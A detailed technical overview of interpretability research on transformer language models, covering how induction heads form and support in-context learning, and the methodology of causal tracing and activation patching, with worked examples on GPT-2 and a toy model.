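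In models with more than one layer, in-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window of training, and then hardly changed. Olsson and colleagues place the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens overall, though they give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. They call the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the model improved faster for a short time. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and showed neither the sudden rise in in-context learning nor the bump.

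After the phase change, a model is better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the phrase occurs several times. It is worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions. An induction head would cause both changes.

Oddly, the final score is almost the same for a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. Comparing other pairs of positions gives a similar result. The large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, their loss falls by about as much as a small model's. A drop of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so the models may not reach similar scores through the same mechanisms.

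The timing alone can't establish that induction heads cause the improvement. Models may be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads only one result. The large models also have so few saved versions that changes at different times could appear simultaneous. Training schedules are another possible explanation. In the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens. That period overlaps with the start of their phase change, although Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that matched the whole window.

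### Smeared keys

If induction heads cause the improvement, a model that can form them more easily should improve earlier. The keys in a first layer normally contain nothing about the previous token, so Olsson and colleagues mixed each key with the one before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j. Each head learns its own number α in training, and the function σ turns α into a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 1, the key is unchanged. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at B is almost entirely the key that A would have had. A head that matches identical tokens will then attend from the later A to B without a previous-token head.

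One-layer models with these "smeared keys" went through the phase change, while ordinary one-layer models did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary ones. The modified models trained the same way as the others, so the training schedule can't account for the difference. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the improvement depends on a general ability to combine heads across layers, since a one-layer model has no second layer.

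The experiment does not isolate induction, because smeared keys let heads use the previous token for any purpose and so make other computations easier too. Olsson and colleagues also ran it only on models with one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

### Removing heads one at a time

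Ablation gave more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across the small models and their saved versions. In each one, they set the head's output to zero and kept all attention patterns fixed at their normal values, as in the 2021 test of virtual heads.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the induction head still attends to B when the previous-token head is removed. The experiment therefore measures what a head contributes to the content that later heads and the logits receive, but not its effect on where later heads attend.

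In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context can improve predictions more, so the score can rise even as the model gets worse.

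Olsson and colleagues also checked whether removing induction heads would reverse the phase change. They compared how the loss on 10,000 individual tokens changed between the start and end of the window with how it changed after each ablation. Ablating an induction head tended to move the losses in the opposite direction, as if undoing part of the phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports exceptions that the researchers could not explain. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head had a similar effect to removing an induction head. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. MLPs also make single ablations harder to interpret because an MLP that can use the output of either of two heads, for example, might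 work almost normally when only one is missing.

### The case for large models

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their larger models because these have more heads, each head takes more compute to test, and the total was too high. Instead, they looked in the 13-billion-parameter model for heads that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens but also did something more abstract on ordinary text.

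One head helped translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word whose translation came next, even when the languages ordered their words differently. Another head worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. Across similar problems, that head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one.

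| Head | Copying score | Prefix matching score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These heads suggest a looser form of the algorithm, in which the model finds something similar to A and predicts something similar to what followed it. The translation head's low copying score is a reason for caution, because it means the head only weakly favours the exact token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the head's output further. Three selected heads can show that such behaviour exists, but they can't show how much in-context learning depends on it.

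Their own assessment of the evidence distinguished between a modest claim and a stronger one:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

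The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rests mainly on those models' similarity to small ones. Both go through the same phase change, form induction heads at the same time and reach about the same in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is the same, but they also point out that larger models have many more heads and could form other useful combinations during the phase change. A "medium" rating for the evidence on most in-context learning seems generous, given that nobody had yet removed an induction head from one of these large models and measured the result.

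### Why induction heads appear suddenly

The 2022 study mostly examined saved versions of models, which can show that parts of a circuit appear together but not which part delayed the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues intervened during training. Their method, called clamping, holds chosen internal values fixed while the rest of the network learns. If a network learns sooner when one step works from the start, learning that step was part of the delay.

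The experiment used a small artificial task. The network sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". It has to give the matching label, here 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network can't memorise that A goes with 0. With 50 characters, five labels and a fifth of the label pairs set aside for testing, there are 50 × 49 × 2 × 16 = 78,400 possible training sequences.

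A two-layer attention-only transformer first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The model also did well on characters and label pairs it had never seen. Singh and colleagues measured a head's strength as its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one.

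All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, although one was much stronger than the rest. Removing that head lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Removing the other seven instead still left accuracy at about 98%, so the strong head and the weaker ones could make up for each other. Removing any single weaker head had almost no visible effect, so the 2022 study's single-head ablations could have missed similar contributions.

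Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. Each of the layer's eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full network. Extra heads therefore seem to speed up training even when the finished network doesn't need them. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and each was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The two-head circuit describes the algorithm well, but in this network several heads shared each role.

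The clamping experiments identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly and interact to produce the sudden change. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had often treated as easy compared with finding the right token. Gradual changes can produce an abrupt one when their effects multiply. For example, if the circuit's effect is the product of three quantities that grow steadily from 0 to 1, the product is only 0.008 when each reaches 0.2. It is 0.125 when each reaches 0.5 and 0.512 when each reaches 0.8, so most of the improvement comes late.

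Properties of the training data also affected when the change occurred in these experiments. However, the task is very different from natural language, so the same three subcircuits may not control the timing in GPT-2.

### Tracing the heads to training data

To find out which natural texts help induction heads form, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted a statistical tool called an influence function. It estimates how some property of a trained model would change if one training sample counted slightly more:

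influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the sample z, and f measures the behaviour of interest, here how well a head performs induction. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the weights change. H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse adjusts for how far the weights would move in each direction. Chen and colleagues calculated this for the weights of one head at a time and approximated H because the exact matrix is too large.

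They applied the method to the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 160 million parameters and public training data. Influence estimates can be wrong, so they checked the estimates by retraining the models. In some runs they skipped the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, and in others they added copies of them. Skipping the samples delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and adding copies made them form sooner. Skipping or adding the same number of random samples had little effect.

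Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), XML, computer code, database entries and meaningless strings that repeated a few characters. This fits the algorithm, since continuing patterns from earlier in the same document helps a model predict such text. Samples that influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others, but they had much less effect on unrelated heads.

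No special batch of data triggered the sudden change. Influential samples appeared evenly throughout the part of training that Chen and colleagues examined, and samples from before or after the change worked about as well as samples from during it. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in a window, and models trained with and without the influential samples ended up with similar scores. Repetitive text seems to affect how quickly induction heads form, but ordinary text contains enough repetition for them to form eventually. As in the artificial task, a gradual process produces the abrupt change.

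Artificial text had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues gave 2,000 influential samples to a language model, which described their patterns and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text during the critical period raised the four models' induction scores by about 10% to 16% by its end. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558. Patterns from the smallest model worked better there than the 160-million-parameter model's own, which raised the score only to 0.521.

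The changes to the data that made induction heads form sooner also made in-context learning improve sooner, and those that delayed the heads delayed the improvement. Chen and colleagues compared the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens, whereas the 2022 study used the loss at token 50 alone. Their average includes opening tokens that have almost no context, so the sizes of the two scores are not comparable.

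They describe the result as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they say a hidden common cause is still possible. The experiment shows that the choice of data affects both the heads and in-context learning. But a model could also learn other ways to use its context from repetitive text, and those would raise its in-context learning score too. Clamping could help separate these possibilities. A researcher could train two models on the same added text and prevent induction heads from forming in one of them. If in-context learning improved equally in both, the heads would not be the reason for the improvement.

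## Causal tracing and activation patching, 2020 to 2024

An induction score measures how a head behaves on repeated random tokens, but not what information it contributes to a particular prediction. Activation patching can help identify that information because it replaces an activation with one from a run that differs from the original in a known way. One of the method's early uses in language models drew on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying how a cause produces its effect.

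### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated attention heads and neurons as mediators between a prompt and a prediction. In statistics, a mediator is a variable through which a cause has an indirect effect. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease, then the drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Medical researchers can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but experimenters can run a model on the same sentence under as many conditions as they like.

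Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. For any component, Vig and colleagues then measured two further effects:

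- The direct effect is the change in the ratio when the prompt contains "man" but the component keeps the value it had with "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the component takes the value it would have with "man".

The experiment that measures the indirect effect is activation patching.

To study attention, the team used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and transferred the attention weights of chosen heads. In GPT-2 small, transferring the weights of 10 heads had as much effect as transferring those of all 144. The first six heads selected by a step-by-step search were all in layers 4 and 5. The effects of single heads added up to within 11.3% of the effect of changing every head at once. The heads therefore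 seem to act largely independently on this task, which isn't true of every behaviour.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar design to find where a model recalls facts. Instead of changing the subject of the sentence to another word, they added random noise to it. Causal tracing takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save the residual stream at every layer and position, along with the probability of "Seattle".
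2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, and it makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they use the noisy embeddings again but put back the clean value at one layer and one position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

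The total effect is the drop in the correct answer's probability from the clean run to the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a restored value is the rise in that probability from the corrupted run to the run with the value restored.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, repeating each case with ten samples of noise. On average, the probability of the right answer fell from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points.

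Restoring the last layers at the final token had a strong effect, as expected, because the model calculates its logits from that vector. More surprisingly, there was a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect. In the Space Needle prompt, that token comes before "is in downtown", so the restored vector can contain information about the landmark but not about which fact is needed to complete the prompt.

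Meng and colleagues next restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points for MLPs, with a window centred on layer 17, and at 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring a window around layer 32 raised the right answer's probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

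The researchers also tested whether the middle MLPs process the information or merely coincide with it. They restored a clean value at the last subject token but froze the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers still worked almost as well as before. A clean value in an early layer seems to help only if the MLPs above it can process it. Freezing the attention layers made no comparable difference.

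From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern in models with up to 20 billion parameters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. These patterns are averages, and there are exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

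### Patching between two real prompts

Noise removes the subject without replacing it with anything definite. The experimenter can instead use a second real prompt with its own correct answer. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, the experimenter copies an internal value from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

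The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several alternatives for the Colosseum prompt:

| Original prompt | Changed prompt | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | The language |
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | The landmark |
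| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | The relation |

Changing "city" to "country" is a relation swap. The landmark stays the same, so patching between these prompts finds the components that determine which property of the landmark the model retrieves.

Components that respond identically to both prompts will not appear in the results, however important they are. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can show where the model distinguishes the two politicians, but not what makes it answer with a country, because both prompts call for one. This selectivity can make a relation swap very precise, but it also means that one swap never gives a full account of a behaviour.

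Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position first, then single heads and MLPs, and finally the connections between them. For this exploratory stage, they suggest prompts that differ in one narrow respect. To confirm a proposed circuit, they vary everything the circuit supposedly depends on, replace all the components outside it at once, and check that the behaviour remains.

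### The normalised score

Logit differences vary between prompts, so researchers usually rescale them. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use,

score = (LD_patched − LD_counterfactual) / (LD_clean − LD_counterfactual).

In all three runs, LD is the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's correct answer. A score of 0 means the patched run behaves like the counterfactual run, and a score of 1 means it behaves like the clean run.

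The milk-bottle prompts from the TransformerLens notebook had logit differences of 4.276 and −2.738. Suppose that copying one head's output from the clean run into the counterfactual run raises the difference from −2.738 to 2. The score is

(2 + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738) = 4.738 / 7.014 ≈ 0.68,

so this patch recovers about two thirds of the gap. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the patch lowered the difference to −3.44, the score would be about −0.1, and the head would be pushing the model away from the right answer.

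The masked diffusion study applies the same formula to probabilities and multiplies by 100. The 47% calculated above for layer 15 of GPT-2 XL is this kind of score and isn't comparable with one based on logits.

### Restoring clean values and inserting counterfactual ones

An experimenter can restore clean values in a counterfactual run to see which ones bring back the right answer, or insert counterfactual values in a clean run to see which ones make the model lose it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that they can give different results. In their example, two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C is connected to the output.

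| Circuit | Restoring one clean value has an effect at | Inserting one counterfactual value has an effect at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one stops C from working. If either input is enough, restoring A alone makes C work, while corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works. An experimenter who only restores or only corrupts activations can therefore miss A and B, two of the three components in this circuit.

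Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Inserting activations from a prompt of random words into the clean run breaks the prediction at either embedding, at the head, or at the neuron. Inserting clean activations into the random-word run restores the prediction only at the neuron, because the head's clean output arrives at a position that holds a random word instead of "Peace".

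Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to recover the prediction, even though the head's output is still wrong in that run. The saved value came from a run in which everything before the neuron was correct, so it already includes the head's contribution. Restoration can therefore succeed at a point that the necessary information passes through without revealing the earlier components that assembled it. A narrower counterfactual that changes only "Nobel" helps show the head's role. Restoring the head alone then brings back "Prize", because the prompt still supplies "Peace".

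With two real prompts, one patched run can count as both a restoring and an inserting experiment. Moving an Eiffel Tower value into the Colosseum run restores "Paris" and displaces "Rome". Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts come in pairs, and each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the counterfactual. With such data, the average scores for restoring and inserting must add up to 1, so running both adds no information about the average. The two directions can still give different results for an individual pair. The choice of direction matters more when the counterfactual has no definite answer, as with noise or random words.

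### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda tested whether Meng and colleagues' result depended on noise. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". In GPT-2 XL, they restored five adjacent MLPs at a time at the last subject token. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in the other landmark instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

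Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

The Mary-and-John sentences provide some evidence of how noise affects a model internally. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, normally give that name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the name movers attended to "John" in the same way. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the name movers split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

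Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that direct the name movers away from one of the names. This repaired the prediction completely after token replacement, with a normalised score of 1.04, but only partly after noise, with a score of 0.49. The noise had apparently disrupted more than the information those heads carry. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noisy embeddings put the model in states that did not occur in training, but they describe their evidence as tentative.

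The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and found that when the two were equal, the total effect was too small to trace anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used can let a model recover the right answer by itself, so they recommend real counterfactual prompts instead. Zhang and Nanda agree, but consider noise a reasonable fallback when no replacement has the right number of tokens.

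Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small where the two methods give conflicting results for particular heads. Their prompts have the form "The organization estimates that 45-", with numbers from 0 to 100. Without intervention, the model's next token was a number with probability 88.1%. They suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. To test this, they replaced each head's contribution with its value on a noisy prompt or on the same prompt with a different number.

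| Heads replaced | Values from a noisy prompt | Values from a prompt with another number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Adding noise implicates both heads because a noisy embedding may not represent a number at all. The matched swap changes only the number's value, so the heads' outputs remain suitable. Both results are correct. A researcher studying how GPT-2 picks a number larger than 45 can ignore these heads, but one studying why it writes a number at all would miss them by relying on the swap.

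Even among real prompts, the choice of which tokens to change can affect which heads an experiment detects. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", their experiments detected at most one of the three name movers. When they replaced the two names at the start of the sentence with random ones, most versions of the experiment detected all three.

### Backup heads and redundant causes

Self-repair can hide a head's importance, as when other heads took over from the three main name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is usually incomplete. They cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, a component that added 2 to a logit would appear to add 0.6, which is still easy to see. The drop of only 5% in the name-mover test suggests that compensation is sometimes much stronger.

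*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects self-repair to preemption, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, a backup head has no visible role until the main head fails. An experimenter can find the backup head by removing the main head and searching again.

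If both rocks hit at the same moment, removing either one changes nothing, so a search that removes one cause at a time finds neither. Mueller calls this overdetermination and suggests that it could arise in a network when a component's response levels off. Suppose a component outputs σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x starts at −3 and each of two neurons adds 6 to it. With both neurons active, x is 9 and the output is 0.9999. With only one, x is 3 and the output is 0.95. With neither, the output is 0.05. Removing one neuron lowers the output by only about 5%, although the two together produce nearly all of it.

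Restoring would find both neurons, because switching on either one raises the output from 0.05 to 0.95. Mueller accepts this answer from Heimersheim and Nanda and extends it beyond matched prompts. He advises researchers both to remove a component where it is active and to activate it where it is normally inactive. Testing combinations also helps, but their number grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a step-by-step search like the one Vig and colleagues used. Such a search needs a visible effect to start from, so in the two-neuron example it would work better with restoring than with removal.

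Mueller also concedes that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that push towards the same answer usually add to one another's effects, so each can still be detected. Backup heads, however, were already a documented problem.

Redundancy affects tests of whole circuits too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. If there are nine, a proposed circuit with any five of them will reproduce the behaviour perfectly, so the test will not reveal that four are missing. A circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested prompts, but may be incomplete.

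Mueller also warns that causation doesn't always carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a head may affect a later head, and the later head may affect the output, without the earlier head making any difference to the output. Researchers therefore need to test each connection in a circuit diagram and separately test whether the earlier head affects the output.

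### The choice of metric

Meng and colleagues used probability to measure effects in their causal traces, but equal changes in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure because it changes only when a patch moves one answer above another.

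Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the right name's logit in the Mary-and-John sentences. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, so a negative effect had to be −0.027 or lower to count. The right name's average probability in the counterfactual run was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, but they detected both heads using logit difference.

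The choice of metric also affects the main result of causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs at the last subject token and compared the total with that for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name. When they corrupted the subject with noise and measured probability, as Meng and colleagues did, the last token's total was 1.74 times the middle tokens' total. When they measured logit difference instead, it was 0.77 times the middle tokens' total. The special status of the last subject token is therefore less certain than the original figures suggest.

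Restoring several layers together also made the peak look sharper. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. These figures reflect the joint effect of the layers in each window and shouldn't be credited to the layer at its centre.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda, partly because components that raise both answers' logits equally don't affect it. However, a patch can improve the logit difference merely by damaging the model. In the milk-bottle example, a patch that damaged the model until both names had equal logits would bring the logit difference from −2.738 to 0. This would give a normalised score of 2.738 / 7.014 ≈ 0.39, although the patch had supplied no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking whether the right answer's logit rose or only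 the wrong answer's fell. They also advise calculating several metrics for every experiment, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

### Tracing as a guide to editing

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by changing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, alters one middle-layer MLP so that the model associates a subject with a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, so successfully inserting a fact is weak evidence that an editing method locates where the model normally stores such facts.

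Mueller reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the places causal tracing identifies are not the best places to edit. Mueller wonders whether causes that patching misses could explain part of the mismatch.

Another explanation is that tracing and editing test different things. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws this distinction by contrasting activation patching with transferring parameters between models. Activation patching locates where information takes effect while the model runs, which may be a point that only routes or combines what earlier parameters produced. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can supply information that the model originally got from another. A high causal tracing score is a reason to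 try editing a layer, but finding the layer that works best requires trial edits at several.

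## Relation swaps on the induction circuit of GPT-2 small

The induction circuit is simple enough that one can predict the results of patching for several counterfactuals. Suppose a clean prompt has the form "A B … C D … A", where each letter stands for one token and the dots for any text in between. The correct continuation is B, and any of three small changes to the prompt would make it D.

| Prompt | Form | Example | Answer |
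| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | A B … C D … A | Michael Jordan met Anna Smith. Michael | Jordan |
| Successor swap | A D … C B … A | Michael Smith met Anna Jordan. Michael | Smith |
| Predecessor swap | C B … A D … A | Anna Jordan met Michael Smith. Michael | Smith |
| Final-token swap | A B … C D … C | Michael Jordan met Anna Smith. Anna | Smith |

The successor swap exchanges B and D, the tokens that come after A and C. The predecessor swap exchanges the first A with C. Both swaps keep all the tokens of the clean prompt, including the last one. A reader would take the two resulting prompts to mean the same thing, since Michael's surname is Smith in both. The final-token swap leaves the two pairs unchanged and replaces the last A with C.

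In an induction circuit, however, the first two swaps have different effects. The successor swap puts a different token at the position the induction head attends to, while the predecessor swap moves A, so the head has to attend to a different position.

### What the two-head algorithm predicts

The toy model with the vocabulary S, A, B, C and D makes these predictions exact. Its induction head matches the current token against the "token before" block at each position. Without filler, the four prompts give the second layer the following information:

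| Prompt | Position 2: token here, token before | Position 4: token here, token before | Last token | Attended position | Copied token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S A B C D A (clean) | B, A | D, C | A | 2 | B |
| S A D C B A (successor) | D, A | B, C | A | 2 | D |
| S C B A D A (predecessor) | B, C | D, A | A | 4 | D |
| S A B C D C (final token) | B, A | D, C | C | 4 | D |

On the clean prompt, the logit of B exceeds the logit of D by 4.80. On each of the three counterfactual prompts, the difference is −4.80. Suppose an experimenter runs a counterfactual prompt and restores one clean value at a time. On the normalised scale, where 0 is counterfactual behaviour and 1 is clean behaviour, a patched run with logit difference LD scores

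(LD + 4.80) / 9.61.

The scores below are predictions from the toy model's invented weights, not measurements on GPT-2.

| Clean value restored | Successor swap | Predecessor swap | Final-token swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token head's output, at positions 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction head's keys | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction head's query at the last token | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction head's attention pattern | 0 | 1 | 1 |
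| Induction head's values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction head's output at the last token | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the successor swap, the previous-token head writes A at position 2 and C at position 4, as it does on the clean prompt, so restoring its output there changes nothing. Its output changes at positions 3 and 5, just after the exchanged tokens, but the query is A, which matches neither B nor D. The attention pattern is therefore the same in both runs, and only the content that the induction head copies differs.

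The predecessor swap leaves B and D in place, so the relevant values are the same in both runs. It exchanges the "token before" blocks at positions 2 and 4, which moves the attention from position 2 to position 4. Restoring the previous-token head's output, the keys or the attention pattern moves it back to position 2.

The final-token swap does not change the previous-token head's output at any position. The attention moves because the query is now C, and restoring either the query or the pattern returns the attention to position 2.

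Restoring the induction head's output gives a score of 1 under all three swaps. An experimenter who patches only induction head outputs could therefore find the right heads with any of these prompts without learning what changed their attention or what they copied.

### One successor position or both

Under the predecessor swap, the previous-token head's output differs from the clean run at two positions that matter, position 2 (B) and position 4 (D). Restoring the clean output at only one of them should recover about half the score.

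Suppose the experimenter restores position 2. The "token before" block there now contains A, as on the clean prompt, but the block at position 4 still contains A. Both match the query, so each position gets about 49% of the attention and the head raises B and D equally. The logit difference is 0, and the score is (0 + 4.80) / 9.61 = 0.5.

If the experimenter restores position 4 instead, the "token before" blocks at positions 2 and 4 both contain C, because position 2 still has its counterfactual value. Nothing matches the query, so the toy head spreads its attention evenly over all six positions. The logit difference is again 0 and the score 0.5. Restoring both positions leaves a single match at position 2 and gives a score of 1.

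The two half scores come from different predictions. With two matches, the toy model gives B a probability of 44%. With none, it gives B 16%, and its most likely prediction is A, which appears twice in the prompt. Neither the logit difference nor the normalised score shows this difference, so the logits of B and D are worth recording separately.

A real induction head may not divide its attention evenly between two matches. If the head puts a share w of its attention on B and the rest on D, and its effect on the logits is proportional to attention, the score for restoring position 2 is w. A hypothetical head that attends more to the later match, with 30% on B and 70% on D, would score 0.3. Restoring position 4 should still give about 0.5, because no position matches.

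The successor swap should not produce such half scores. Restoring the residual stream at position 2 puts B back at the position the head already attends to, and the score rises to about 1. Restoring position 4 has almost no effect, since the head gives that position less than 1% of its attention.

### Keys or queries

The predecessor swap can also distinguish K-composition from pointer arithmetic, the alternative in which a duplicate-token head finds the earlier copy of the current token and the induction head attends to the position after it. On the clean prompt S A B C D A, the duplicate-token head would write "position 1" at the last token. On the predecessor swap S C B A D A, it would write "position 3". The swap would therefore change the induction head's query but not its keys, which contain only positions.

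| Clean value restored, predecessor swap | K-composition | Pointer arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction head's keys | 1 | 0 |
| Induction head's query | 0 | 1 |

The other swaps are less useful for this purpose. Under the successor swap, neither method predicts any change in keys or queries. Under the final-token swap, both predict that the query changes, so an experimenter would have to go back a step and patch the duplicate-token head.

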